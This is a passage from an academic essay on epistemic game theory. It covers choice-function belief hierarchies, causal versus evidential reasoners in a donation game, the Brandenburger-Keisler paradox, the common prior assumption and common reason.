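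A first-order preference ranks bets on the other player's act. A second-order preference ranks bets on both the other player's act and their first-order preferences, and so on. Alfredo Di Tillio took the same approach in 2008 and built a universal preference structure, one into which every smaller structure of its kind fits. As Galeazzi and Marti describe it, he assumed a finite set of outcomes and required only that preferences be transitive and rank every bet at least as good as itself. An agent in his structure may be unable to compare two bets.

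### Choice functions

Preferences are still too narrow for minimax regret, which gives no fixed ranking of acts. A choice function avoids this limitation. For every finite set of options F, it names the options the agent would be willing to choose:

$$C(F) \subseteq F.$$

Recall the Ida who minimizes regret and thinks that the probability of r is between 0.25 and 1. Galeazzi and Marti describe her by

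$$C(\{u,m,c,d\}) = \{u,m,c\}, \qquad C(\{m,c,d\}) = \{c\}.$$

These choices rule out a fixed ranking, as the previous section explained. They also rule out preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. With such preferences, m is acceptable in the larger set only if Ida prefers nothing in that set to m. Then she can't prefer anything in the smaller set to m either, so m should have remained acceptable.

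Adding an option can have a similar effect. Offered only u and m, this Ida chooses u, which yields more against l and the same against r. When c is added, she is indifferent among all three. Because c yields 3 against r, u and m now both have a maximum regret of 3, and u's advantage against l no longer matters. Even if this is a defect of minimax regret, some agents might choose this way, and Joe would need to be able to represent that if he suspected Ida was one of them.

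### Building every order

Galeazzi and Marti build a hierarchy out of choice functions. Write ΓX for the set of all choice functions over bets on X, where a bet may have only finitely many different outcomes. Ida's first-order attitudes are her choices among bets on Joe's act, and his are his choices among bets on hers:

$$\Omega_{i,1} = \Gamma A_j, \qquad \Omega_{j,1} = \Gamma A_i.$$

Each later level adds bets on the attitudes constructed at the level before:

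$$\Omega_{i,n+1} = \Gamma(A_j \times \Omega_{j,n}), \qquad \Omega_{j,n+1} = \Gamma(A_i \times \Omega_{i,n}).$$

For example, Joe may be either a completely ignorant maximin reasoner, who will choose only l, or an expected-utility maximizer who is indifferent between l and r. These are different first-order attitudes. At the second level, Ida can choose between a bet that pays if Joe is the first kind and one that pays if he is the second. At the third level, Joe can bet on which of those two bets she would take.

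The natural counterpart of coherence requires Ida to treat a bet the same way at one level as at the level below if the bet does not depend on the information added at the higher level. The set $\Omega_i$ contains all infinite sequences of attitudes, one from each level, that satisfy this condition, and $\Omega_j$ contains the corresponding sequences for Joe. Galeazzi and Marti prove three theorems about these sets.

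**Theorem 1** is the counterpart of the result for probabilities:

$$\Omega_i \simeq \Gamma(A_j \times \Omega_j), \qquad \Omega_j \simeq \Gamma(A_i \times \Omega_i).$$

Each complete, coherent sequence of Ida's attitudes corresponds to exactly one choice function over bets on Joe's act and Joe's own complete sequence, and every such choice function is the attitude of some type. The *universal choice structure* $\mathcal{U}$ consists of the sets $\Omega_i$ and $\Omega_j$ and these two correspondences.

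**Theorem 2** concerns all other choice structures, which may have as few types as the table for Alice and Bob. For every choice structure $\mathcal{X}$ there is exactly one structure-preserving map

$$v : \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{U}.$$

Each type in the smaller structure therefore corresponds to a specific type in the universal one that has the same attitudes at every order. Galeazzi and Marti also show that the universal structure contains no duplicates, so any two different types in it differ in some choice at some order.

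**Theorem 3** relates choices to preferences. If $\Omega'_i$ and $\Omega'_j$ are the sets of all preference hierarchies, then

$$\Omega'_i \simeq \text{a subspace of } \Omega_i, \qquad \Omega'_j \simeq \text{a subspace of } \Omega_j.$$

As usual, an agent with preferences chooses an option if she prefers no other available option to it. Probabilistic hierarchies in turn fit inside the preference hierarchies. A single structure can therefore describe Ida's and Joe's uncertainty, at every order, about whether the other maximizes expected utility, uses maximin or minimizes regret.

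Choice functions do omit some information about preferences. An agent who is indifferent between two options and an agent who cannot compare them will both accept either one, so their choice functions are the same. Galeazzi and Marti treat them as one case and restrict the preferences in Theorem 3 accordingly.

The agents are also restricted in what they can bet on. Every event in $\Omega_i$ is a finite combination of conditions, each about one order of attitudes, so it can concern only finitely many orders. Joe can bet that Ida minimizes regret, that she expects him to do so, or on any such statement up to the hundredth order, but he generally can't place one bet on the statements of all orders together. The structure includes the pairs of types for which regret minimization is common belief, but "this is common belief between us" is usually not an event the agents can bet on. This restriction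 lets Galeazzi and Marti do without the topological assumptions of the earlier theorems.

### What a type does not settle

The universal structure includes a type for Bob whatever he is like, so Alice learns nothing about him from its existence. Galeazzi and Marti place no further conditions on a choice function, so some types choose the smaller of two certain payoffs, and some expect everyone else to do so. Theorem 1 gives no reason to think these types are less likely than an expected-utility maximizer, and it does not determine which type a rational agent should be.

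Knowing Bob's type would not quite be enough to predict his act either. In a choice structure, a player's state consists of a type and the act the player chooses, and the two can conflict. Ida's type may call for u while she chooses d. Galeazzi and Marti therefore interpret types as attitudes rather than behaviour, and leave the proper interpretation to future philosophical work. To predict Joe, Ida must also assume that he acts on his attitudes.

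In *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations*, Zoble (2025) studies an assumption of this kind for a wide range of rules. Game theorists normally ask whether an act is a best response to a belief. Zoble replaces "is a best response to" with an arbitrary relation E between a player's acts and probability distributions over the other player's acts. He then compares the acts that survive repeated elimination under E with those consistent with E and common belief in E.

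In a finite game the two sets are the same, which can be shown by constructing a finite list with one type for each surviving act. Each type holds a belief that justifies its act and gives positive probability only to the other player's surviving acts. It also expects each of those acts to come from the type created for that act. No type then expects anyone to violate E, so no type expects anyone to expect a violation, and so on. The finite list therefore supports common belief in E.

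With infinitely many acts, this construction can fail, because the beliefs must also fit together so that the types can assign probabilities to one another. Zoble shows that if every surviving act in every game with bounded payoffs had a type to justify it, then all sets of real numbers would be Lebesgue measurable, meaning roughly that each would have a well-defined length. Under the usual axioms of set theory, which include the axiom of choice, some sets are not measurable, so some infinite game has an act that survives every round of elimination but that no type can justify. This does not affect Alice and Bob, who have two acts each. A more relevant restriction is that E relates an act to a single probability distribution, so Zoble's framework covers many unusual rules for acting on one distribution but not maximin over a set of distributions.

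### Causal and evidential reasoners

None of this yet covers the disagreement that started the regress. In a choice structure, the outcome of a bet depends only on the other player's act and type, so the structure can't represent the evidence that an evidential reasoner's own act gives her about the other player's act.

Recall the evidential Alice who cooperates in the donation game because she thinks Bob will do so with probability 0.9 if she cooperates and 0.2 if she defects. Written as bets, her two options are:

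| | If Bob cooperates | If Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet C** | 2 | −1 |
| **Bet D** | 3 | 0 |

Suppose that she has already made her move, and a stranger offers her a choice of one of these bets on the side. Her choice is no evidence about Bob, so she will take D, which pays 1 more whatever he does. Alice therefore chooses C as a move in the game and D as a side bet. A choice function has to give one answer for the pair {C, D}, because it treats bets with the same outcomes in the same states as the same option. It could give C, since Galeazzi and Marti allow any answer, but then it would describe someone who prefers to be paid less in every state, which an evidential reasoner does not.

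The opposite problem arises when Alice thinks that her act and Bob's are unrelated. She then defects whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory, and her attitudes at every order can be the same in both cases. The only difference is what she would do if she came to think that Bob reasoned like her. The hierarchy does not capture this difference, though Bob may have good reason to care about it.

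This problem predates choice structures. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that other agents' acts are "just facts about an uncertain world", like chance events and natural disasters. Epistemic game theorists, who study the beliefs behind players' choices, usually describe players who have already chosen but do not yet know what the others chose. The Encyclopedia notes that this raises the question of how a player's choice might be correlated with her information about the others. A player who has chosen has one probability distribution over Bob's acts, but an evidential reasoner also needs the one she would have had if she had chosen differently.

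One remedy is to put both into the type. A type of player i would then consist of a decision theory and one probability distribution for each of i's own acts:

$$\theta_i : T_i \to D \times \Delta(A_j \times T_j)^{A_i}.$$

Here D is a finite list of decision theories, and the exponent means there is one distribution for every act in $A_i$. Alice's two distributions give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 that Bob cooperates. An evidential Alice evaluates each act with its own distribution. If a causal Alice thinks beforehand that she is equally likely to cooperate or defect, she averages the two and gets a probability of 0.55. She expects 0.65 from cooperating and 1.65 from defecting, so she defects. The two Alices now have the same beliefs but different types, and Bob can have beliefs about which one he faces.

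Because D and $A_i$ are finite, each type is a label plus a finite collection of ordinary probability distributions. The constructions for probabilistic hierarchies would probably carry over with little change, but this is a sketch, not a theorem. It also covers only games like the donation game, in which neither player's act influences the other's. In general, a causal reasoner needs beliefs about what her acts would bring about, and these can't always be recovered by averaging.

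Galeazzi and Marti mention an alternative closer to their own framework. Following Di Tillio, one could use a single set of states, each of which fixes both players' acts and types, and let the players bet on any of these. They mention it because it allows players to be uncertain about their own types. It would also let Alice bet that she and Bob will make the same choice, so her bets could show that she expects their acts to match. The structure would still need a rule for how that expectation affects her move in the game, and causal and evidential theorists disagree about that rule.

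### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

A universal structure contains every coherent hierarchy of the kind it was built for, but this does not mean that its types can hold every possible belief. Brandenburger and Keisler show in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* that no model can allow every belief if the players can describe the model in a sufficiently rich language.

Their argument depends on a distinction between believing and assuming. Someone's *assumption* is their strongest belief, the one that implies all their others. If the states Alice considers possible for Bob are exactly those in which he is evidential and will cooperate, she believes that he is evidential, but she assumes that he is evidential and will cooperate. Formally, she believes a set of Bob's states if it includes every state she considers possible, and assumes it if it contains those states and no others.

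Now suppose that Alice believes that Bob assumes that she believes that his assumption is wrong. Does she believe that his assumption is wrong?

- If she does, then what Bob assumes is true, because he assumes precisely that she believes this. So in her view his assumption is right, and she does not believe that it is wrong.
- If she doesn't, then what he assumes is false. So in her view his assumption is wrong, and she does believe that it is wrong.

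Both answers lead to a contradiction, so Alice cannot have the belief we started with. Brandenburger and Keisler compare the result to Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that don't contain themselves.

Yamada (2026), in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, compares the Brandenburger–Keisler belief to Moore's paradox, the oddity of asserting "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is". People who are aware of their own beliefs cannot consistently believe that sentence, though they could without that awareness. Yamada finds that the Brandenburger–Keisler belief is impossible for any agent whose beliefs are consistent, even one with no insight into what she believes. Assuming less self-aware agents therefore would not remove the problem.

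A belief model specifies each player's possible states and, for each state, which of the other player's states that player considers possible. A model is *complete* for a language if, whenever a statement in the language about one player is true in some state, the other player assumes it in some state. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no belief model is complete for a language that contains first-order logic (the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some") applied to the model itself, so there is always something one player can express about the other but never assume.

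Counting is enough to prove a cruder version of the result. Suppose Bob has three states and Alice has at most three. Bob's states form seven non-empty sets, and Alice assumes exactly one set in each of her states, so there are at least four sets she never assumes. Infinite models have the same problem if every set of states counts as expressible. First-order logic can express far fewer sets, so the paradox is needed to show that a gap remains.

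The theorem does not apply to the universal structures because they restrict what the agents can have beliefs about. Mertens, Zamir, Brandenburger and Dekel did this with topological conditions, and Galeazzi and Marti did it by admitting only finite combinations of events. Brandenburger and Keisler show that restrictions can also work for their own models, since complete models exist for a language that includes "and", "or", "every", "some", "believes" and "assumes", but not "not". *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) likewise traces the contradiction to predicates definable in the model's own first-order language, and notes that complete models exist in some other cases.

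So the theorem rules out a description in which the agents can assume everything that an outside theorist could say about them. This limits game theorists, because some of their arguments for particular solutions depend on complete models. The doubts that threatened cooperation in the donation game were simpler. "Bob thinks that I think that he is probably a causal reasoner" is a belief of finite order about a decision theory, and it doesn't refer to its own truth. Types can represent that belief and each of the higher-order doubts behind it, as long as they also record how each player expects the other's choice to vary with their own.

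## Where could the probabilities come from?

A type can assign any probability to Bob being an evidential reasoner, so Alice can't work out from a description of the hierarchy of beliefs whether her probability should be 0.6 or 0.2. She also needs some basis for her beliefs about what Bob believes. Economists have mostly relied on an assumption about where everyone's beliefs started.

### A common prior

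A common prior is one probability distribution over all combinations of the agents' types. Each agent learns her own type and conditions on it, and her beliefs about the others follow. In this invented example, the prior favours agents who think alike:

| | Bob evidential | Bob causal |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice evidential** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Alice causal** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

An evidential Alice looks only at the first row and assigns probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 to Bob being evidential. A causal Alice assigns it 0.2, and the same holds for Bob's beliefs about her. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each player's evidential type expects 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 from cooperating if the other's evidential type also cooperates, so both can cooperate.

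In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi called a game consistent if all the players' beliefs can be derived from a single distribution like this. He argued for modeling a situation as a consistent game unless there are special reasons not to, and he extended his theory to inconsistent games.

The best argument for a common prior appeals to rationality. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, describes it as the view that perfectly rational agents with the same information would not disagree. On this view, if Alice and Bob give different probabilities to the same thing, one of them must know something the other doesn't, and they must have agreed before either learned anything private. Aumann, who defended it, contrasted probabilities with tastes. Nobody can be an expert on what Alice should like,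 but she can sensibly ask an expert how likely something is, and we criticize people who let their wishes affect their estimates.

The assumption rules out many beliefs that look harmless, including those of the four types in the previous section's table. There, evidential Alice thinks Bob is 1.5 times as likely to be evidential as causal, and causal Bob thinks Alice is a quarter as likely to be evidential as causal. A common prior consistent with both beliefs must make "both evidential" 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 times as likely as "both causal". But the beliefs of causal Alice and evidential Bob require these two cases to be equally likely, so no common prior fits all four types.

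Agents in this position can find a bet that all their types expect to profit from. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* credits Morris, Samet and Feinberg with independent proofs that such a bet exists exactly when the agents have no common prior. In our table, Bob could pay Alice 7 if only she is evidential and 8 if only he is, and Alice could pay Bob 4 if both are evidential and 3 if both are causal. Evidential Alice expects to gain 0.4, causal Alice 0.3, evidential Bob 0.4 and causal Bob 1, even though whatever one player wins, the other loses. Defenders of the common prior take such bets as a sign that something is wrong with the agents' beliefs.

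The common prior assumption describes people poorly. Hédoin points out that it implies no trade in situations where investors trade all the time, and he cites sports betting, where people with the same information still disagree. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, takes up Aumann's question of why economists let each person have their own utility function but not their own probabilities. One common answer is that a theorist who may choose each agent's prior can explain anything. Hédoin replies that a theorist who may choose each agent's preferences has the same freedom.

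Another objection is that very few beliefs are consistent with a common prior. Nyarko (2010), in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, proves that such beliefs have measure zero among all possible beliefs. The four rows of our small table contain four free numbers, but a prior over four cells has only three, because the cells must sum to 1. Four numbers picked at random will therefore almost certainly not fit any prior. With three players who have two types each, the players' beliefs contain 18 free numbers and the prior only 7. Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, show that for some arrangements of the players' information, consistent beliefs are not rare. Correct answers to a sum are also rare among possible answers, so I think the rarity of consistent beliefs matters only if nothing else singles them out.

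Hanson (2006) asks what an agent should believe about the origin of her own prior. Suppose Alice starts out thinking that most people are evidential reasoners and Bob starts out thinking that few are. On Hanson's condition, Alice must believe that her prior would have been different only in circumstances where the chances of people being evidential reasoners were different, and that variations in Bob's prior have no such connection with the truth. Bob must believe the reverse. If they agree that both priors came from accidents of upbringing, neither can keep thinking that their own prior tracked the facts and the other's did not. Hanson concludes that agents who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors. The argument is good for agents who share an account of how minds like theirs come about, but strangers may well disagree about that too.

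### Agents who never shared a starting point

Alice and Bob never met to agree on probabilities before learning which decision theories they follow. Faruk Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (2023), a reprint of a 1998 article, raises this objection to Aumann's use of a common prior to derive a prediction about rational players. Gul distinguishes two readings of the prior. On the first, it represents what the players believed at an actual earlier time. On the second, only their present hierarchies of belief are real, and the prior is a by-product of the notation.

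Both readings are a problem for Aumann. If the prior stage was real, the players had beliefs about their own later acts, and it is unclear why those beliefs should have been the same for everyone. Gul thinks that if it wasn't real, an assumption about priors has no meaning. Aumann replied that the prior stage can be hypothetical, like many of the situations in which theorists test their axioms. Hédoin finds this reply circular, because agents with the same information have the same probabilities in Aumann's hypothetical stage, and that is the assumption in question.

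The stage before an agent learns her type is harder to imagine for decision theories than for most of the things economists put into types. A bidder can easily picture the time before she learned what a painting was worth to her. To do the same for her decision theory, Alice must imagine having beliefs about Bob without knowing how she would turn beliefs into choices. This is coherent if she thinks of herself as someone who might have had a different education, but it is strange to ask this of an agent who was never uncertain about which decision theory she used.

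*Iterated Expectations and Common Priors* (Samet 1998) shows that we can define a common prior without referring to an earlier stage, using a test that involves only present beliefs. In Samet's example, two economists, Adam and Eve, are asked what return they expect on a share, then what each expects the other to have answered, and so on.

We can put the same questions to Alice and Bob, using the first table in this section and supposing that both are evidential. Alice gives 0.8 to Bob's being evidential. Bob doesn't know her answer, but he gives 0.8 to her being evidential, in which case she said 0.8, and 0.2 to her being causal, in which case she said 0.2. He therefore expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A causal Bob would have expected 0.32. When we ask Alice what she expects Bob's answer to be, she gets 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.608. The nth answer is

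$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6^n,$$

which tends to 0.5, the prior probability that Bob is evidential. If both had been causal, the answers would have risen towards 0.5 from below.

Samet's theorem covers models with finitely many states in which every player always gives the actual state some positive probability. Take any quantity f whose value depends on the state, and any endless order of questioning $i_1, i_2, \ldots$ in which every player's turn keeps coming round. The answers always converge, and their limit is common knowledge. If the model doesn't split into separate parts that the players can commonly tell apart, a common prior π exists if and only if, for each f, every order of questioning leads to the same limit:

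$$\lim_{n\to\infty} E_{i_n} \cdots E_{i_2} E_{i_1} f = \sum_{\omega} \pi(\omega)\, f(\omega).$$

The previous section's table fails this test. Let f be 1 if both agents are evidential and 0 otherwise. The answers converge to about 0.247 if we ask Alice first and about 0.296 if we ask Bob first.

Hellman (2011), in *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors*, extends the result to certain infinite models by using running averages of the answers. Di Tillio, in *Iterated Expectations with Common Beliefs*, shows why the condition about positive probability is harder to drop: the answers may never settle down if a player can give probability zero to the actual state. Alice is such a player if she is wrongly certain of what Bob thinks of her.

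Samet's theorem therefore answers part of Gul's objection by giving the common prior a meaning in terms of agents' current beliefs. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, also restate the assumption for agents with no earlier stage. But neither result gives Alice a reason to hold beliefs that pass the test, or a way to choose a prior.

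Alice shouldn't act on the limit either. If the prior instead gives each mixed case probability 0.4 and each matching case 0.1, an evidential Alice gives only 0.2 to Bob's being evidential. She then expects at most 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 from cooperating, so she defects. The successive answers are 0.2, 0.68 and 0.392, and they tend to 0.5 as before, even though her choice is now the opposite. Samet's numbers are also averages. The 0.68 doesn't show that Bob thinks Alice said either 0.8 or 0.2, and whether the other agent's number is above 1/3 can matter more than its average.

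Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, shows that a common prior barely restricts any belief that Alice could write down. He proves that in a finite model, a common prior restricts beliefs up to any given order only by requiring the agents to agree about what has probability zero. If they do, then for any number N there is another finite model with a common prior and the same beliefs up to order N.

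Lipman's example has two people who openly disagree about whether an asset is worth 1 or 2. The owner gives probability 2/3 to 1, the buyer gives it 1/3, and both would be glad to trade at 1.5. To turn the disagreement into a difference in information, Lipman makes two copies of each possibility and treats all four as equally likely. The owner can't tell the two low copies from the first high copy, so he gives 2/3 to a low value. The buyer can't tell the first low copy from the two high copies, so she gives it 1/3. In the first copy of either possibility, both have their original opinions about the value, but now they also have a common prior. The owner's second-order belief has changed, however, because he has to allow for the second low copy, in which the buyer would know that the value is low. With more copies, Lipman can make the first discrepancy appear at any higher order he likes.

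The same applies to the four types that lacked a common prior. Alice and Bob could list all their beliefs up to the hundredth order without being able to tell that they lacked one. (Lipman notes that, in one sense of closeness, almost all beliefs are therefore close to beliefs with a common prior. Nyarko's result points the other way, so "almost all" is a poor guide here.) So a common prior can relate Alice's beliefs to one another once she has them, but the probabilities have to come from somewhere else.

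### Frequencies in a population

*Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes players with a common prior as if someone had drawn them at random from populations in which the proportions of types are common knowledge. Sometimes this is literally true, and then there is nothing mysterious about the prior stage. Suppose there are two equally large schools. About 89% of the pupils at one are evidential reasoners, and about 11% at the other. A coin toss sent Alice and Bob to the same school, but neither knows which kind it was. Both are then evidential with probability 0.4, both causal with probability 0.4, and each mixed case has probability 0.1, which is the prior we started with. Alice's own decision theory is evidence about her school and so about Bob. (Whether her *choice* is further evidence is a separate matter.)

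The best-known real-life data on these proportions come from the PhilPapers surveys, in which David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem. Evidential theory recommends taking one box, and causal theory recommends taking both. In 2009, about 21% accepted or leaned towards one box and about 31% towards two, while nearly half gave some other answer. In 2020, the figures were about 31% for one box and 39% for two.

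Suppose Alice treats the share of one-boxers as the probability that Bob is evidential, and assumes as before that he will match her if he is. She should cooperate if the share is above 1/3. Her decision then depends on whom she counts:

| Philosophers counted | Share choosing one box | Evidential Alice |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents, 2009 | 21% | defects |
| Those who chose one or two boxes, 2009 | 40% | cooperates |
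| All respondents, 2020 | 31% | defects |
| Those who chose one or two boxes, 2020 | 44% | cooperates |

Specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes by more than two to one in 2009, so if Bob is a specialist, the share favouring one box is again below 1/3, even among those who took a side. Bob belongs to many groups, each with its own frequency, and the data don't determine which group Alice should use. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. The usual advice is to use the narrowest group with good data, but there were only a few dozen specialists, and if Bob is not a philosopher, none of these groups includes him.

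Even a perfect survey of opinions would be weak evidence about the rules people follow. A philosopher who answers "two boxes" is saying which act is rational in a hypothetical case with a nearly infallible predictor. She has no money at stake, and might act differently in a prisoner's dilemma against a colleague. The same answer can also fit several rules. Followers of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and evidential theorists both take one box, but for different reasons, and the two theories may disagree about when another agent is similar enough to cooperate with. Someone unsure whether causal or evidential theory is right may take one box because there is much more to gain if evidential theory is right. People who answered "other" would still have to choose if they faced such a case, and their answer doesn't show what they would do.

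More data may not help if Alice and Bob interpret the answers differently. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) find that people who are uncertain how to interpret what they observe may keep disagreeing even if they see the same endless sequence of signals. The common claim that enough shared experience removes differences between priors therefore does not always hold.

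Alice and Bob can have the same unlimited survey data and still disagree about the share of evidential reasoners. Suppose exactly 40% of a huge population say they would choose one box. Alice thinks 90% of people give the answer that matches the rule they really follow, whichever rule it is. If x is the share of evidential reasoners, then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.4, so x is 0.375. Bob thinks only 70% of answers match, which makes x 0.25. Their estimates fall on opposite sides of 1/3. To settle the disagreement, they would need to see what people do as well as what they say. Agents who play repeatedly can do that, but Alice and Bob meet only once.

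Frequencies have a clear advantage over a bare common prior because someone can check them. If the proportions are common knowledge, they also supply the higher-order beliefs, which a survey Alice read in private does not.

### Indifference and simplicity

If Alice has no data, she might spread her probability evenly over the possible decision theories. Hédoin reports that Harsanyi thought rationality could fix a unique set of probabilities in a given situation, and that he suggested indifference and simplicity among the criteria for finding it. This approach is attractive because any other starting point would favour some theories over others without evidence, and because everyone who used the same criteria would get the same prior.

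Alice's probability that Bob is evidential depends on which theories she lists. If she lists only causal and evidential theory, the probability is 1/2, and she expects 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 from cooperating. If she adds maximin expected utility and minimax regret, which both defect in this game because defecting is dominant, the probability falls to 1/4 and she expects −0.25. She might object that the additions are redundant, since three of the four rules behave the same way here, and she could instead group rules by what they do in the donation game, which brings the probability back to 1/2. But then she would need a new prior for every game, and her opinion of Bob would change with the payoffs even though Bob had not changed.

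Using a continuous family of rules doesn't settle the probabilities. Suppose Bob gives weight w to the evidential ranking of acts and 1 − w to the causal one. If he is certain that the other agent will match him, he cooperates when w is above 1/3. Alice gives this a probability of 2/3 if she spreads her probability evenly over w, but 8/9 if she spreads it evenly over w², which labels the same rules. Decision theory gives her no basis for choosing between the two labels.

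Simplicity might do better than equal shares, because it gives a reason to favour some rules over others. A standard way to make it precise is to write each rule as a string of binary digits and halve its probability for each extra digit. But the length of a rule depends on the language. In a language with a short symbol for conditional probability, evidential theory may be two digits shorter than causal theory, which gives it a probability of 4/5 if these are the only two rules. In a language with a short symbol for "causes", evidential theory may be two digits longer and get 1/5. Alice is using simplicity because she lacks the evidence that would soon outweigh a two-digit difference. It is also doubtful that simple rules are the common ones. People get their habits of choice from upbringing, training and imitation, which need not favour short descriptions.

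Hédoin has a different objection, which applies even if everyone could agree on the best criteria. He supposes that Ann uses some set of criteria to determine her beliefs about social events, and asks whether she can assume that Bob uses them too. What happens depends partly on what Bob believes, so if he doesn't use the criteria, Ann's beliefs may be inaccurate. She therefore also has to estimate whether he uses them.

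I think this objection goes too far when applied to Alice's first-order belief. She can divide her probability evenly between the decision theories that Bob might follow even if he has never heard of the principle of indifference, because his theory doesn't depend on how she assigns probabilities. The objection works from the second order up, since to say what Bob thinks about *her* theory, she needs to know how he forms such opinions. If she assumes that he applies indifference to the same list, she gets 1/2 at every order, but only because she has assumed that they share a method.

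### Sets of probabilities

Perhaps Alice should admit that she has no single probability for Bob's type. The surveys, lists and languages above produced probabilities from about 0.2 to 0.8, and picking one would be arbitrary. She could instead keep every probability she can't rule out, as the maximin and regret-minimizing reasoners did for Joe's acts. This set plausibly represents what she knows, and she wouldn't have to choose a reference class or a list of rules before she could believe anything.

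The drawback of using a range is that Alice may need a further rule to choose an act. Suppose she narrows the range to between 0.2 and 0.6 and still assumes that Bob will match her if he is evidential and defect if he isn't. Cooperating then has an expected utility between −0.4 and 0.8, and defecting has an expected utility of 0. Under maximin she defects, because cooperating could have an expected utility as low as −0.4. Under minimax regret she cooperates, because she would lose at most 0.4 by wrongly cooperating but as much as 0.8 by wrongly defecting. A more permissive rule, which accepts any act that is best for at least one probability in the range, allows both. All three rules compare evidential expected utilities, so her evidential theory alone no longer settles what she does.

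Alice's imprecision about Bob's decision theory then makes Bob uncertain about a further part of hers, namely how she deals with ranges. Even if he knows that she is evidential and knows her range, he can't predict her act without knowing this. If she uses the permissive rule, he can't predict her act even when he knows that she uses it, unless he has some reason to think that she will break the tie as he does.

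Ranges also tend to widen at higher orders. Go back to the prior that gave an evidential agent 0.8, but suppose that an evidential agent's probability that the other is evidential lies anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and a causal agent's anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4. If we put Samet's questions to two evidential agents, tracking the lowest and highest possible answers, we get:

| Question | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
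|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.825 |
| Limit | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The lowest answer to the second question, for example, is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The range is 0.3 wide at the first order, includes numbers on both sides of 1/3 by the third question, and doubles to 0.6 in the limit.

People's behaviour is not a reliable guide to such ranges. A person who refuses to bet either way on Bob's decision theory seems to have a range of probabilities. But Morris shows in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* that two people with precise probabilities will also refuse to bet at intermediate odds if they have different priors and each has some private information. This is partly because a stranger's eagerness to take the other side suggests that the stranger knows something.

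A range of probabilities is no problem for Alice if the same act is best across all of it. In the last example, an evidential agent expects between 0.8 and 1.7 from cooperating if the other evidential type cooperates too, and 0 from defecting. She would cooperate under maximin, minimax regret or the permissive rule, so neither agent needs to know which of these rules the other uses. It also doesn't matter that the range widens at higher orders, as long as the limits 0.6 and 0.9 are common knowledge. Rough information about how people reason can therefore be enough for cooperation, but only if it is public.

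## Can a shared standard of reasoning supply every order of belief?

In the last example, evidential agents could cooperate because the limits on their probabilities were common knowledge. Lewis's account of common knowledge suggests how a single public event could supply every order of belief.

### Three orders from one announcement

Suppose a teacher whom Alice and Bob both trust tells them, as they sit side by side, that both of them are evidential reasoners. Call the event of her saying so A, and call what she said φ. The announcement meets Lewis's three conditions for common knowledge of φ. (As before, A "indicates" something to Alice if reason to believe that A happened would give her reason to believe that thing.)

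Vromen lays out the steps that lead from here to the higher orders. For Alice they are:

1. **First order.** Alice has reason to believe that the teacher spoke, and this indicates φ to her. So she has reason to believe φ.
2. **Second order.** A indicates to Alice that Bob has reason to believe that the teacher spoke. If she has reason to think that he draws the same conclusions from A as she does, A also indicates to her that he has reason to believe φ. So she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe φ.
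3. **Third order.** Bob can go through step 2 about Alice, so A indicates to him that she has reason to believe φ. She has reason to think that he can draw this conclusion. So she has reason to believe that he has reason to believe that she has reason to believe φ.

The fourth order applies the same reasoning to the third, and so on. Only the first step works without the premise that the two share standards of inference and background information, and have reason to believe that they do. Vromen writes this premise as

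$$\operatorname{Ind}_i(A, R_j(A\text{ holds})) \wedge \operatorname{Ind}_i(A, \varphi) \rightarrow \operatorname{Ind}_i(A, R_j\varphi),$$

where R means "has reason to believe" and Ind means "A indicates to". He points out that Lewis never derives it from his definitions, so it has to count as an axiom. In *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden derive it from two assumptions. One is that if A indicates something to Alice, she has reason to believe that A indicates it to Bob as well. The other lets her combine this with her reason to believe that Bob knows A happened.

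Alice and Bob need to share only a fairly narrow standard of reasoning. A causal and an evidential theorist disagree about how to act on their beliefs, but they can agree that a trusted teacher's word is a reason to believe what she says. Alice's doubt about Bob's decision theory therefore doesn't break the chain of beliefs about each other's beliefs. The chain does break if she suspects that he takes the teacher for a joker, because she then loses her reason to think that he has a reason to believe φ, even though she keeps her own.

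The chain also consists of reasons to believe things, whereas people act on what they actually believe. Lewis held that anyone who has reason to believe something will come to believe it if they are rational enough. So to infer that Bob believes φ from the fact that he has reason to, Alice must also think he is rational enough to have drawn the conclusion. She needs a further assumption of this kind at each higher order.

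### Common reason

*Common reasoning in games* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2014) extends Lewis's idea from facts to standards of rational choice. It represents a way of reasoning as a list of axioms and a list of inference rules, which always include the rules of logic. The theorems are the statements one can derive from the axioms in finitely many steps. Someone who accepts the axioms and rules has reason to believe every theorem.

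Each player has her own private reasoning. Common reason is a further set of axioms and rules that every player accepts and attributes to the others. Three conditions connect the two:

- every player can tell what the theorems of common reason are;
- every player accepts those theorems in her own reasoning;
- within common reason, one may infer from any theorem that each player has reason to believe it.

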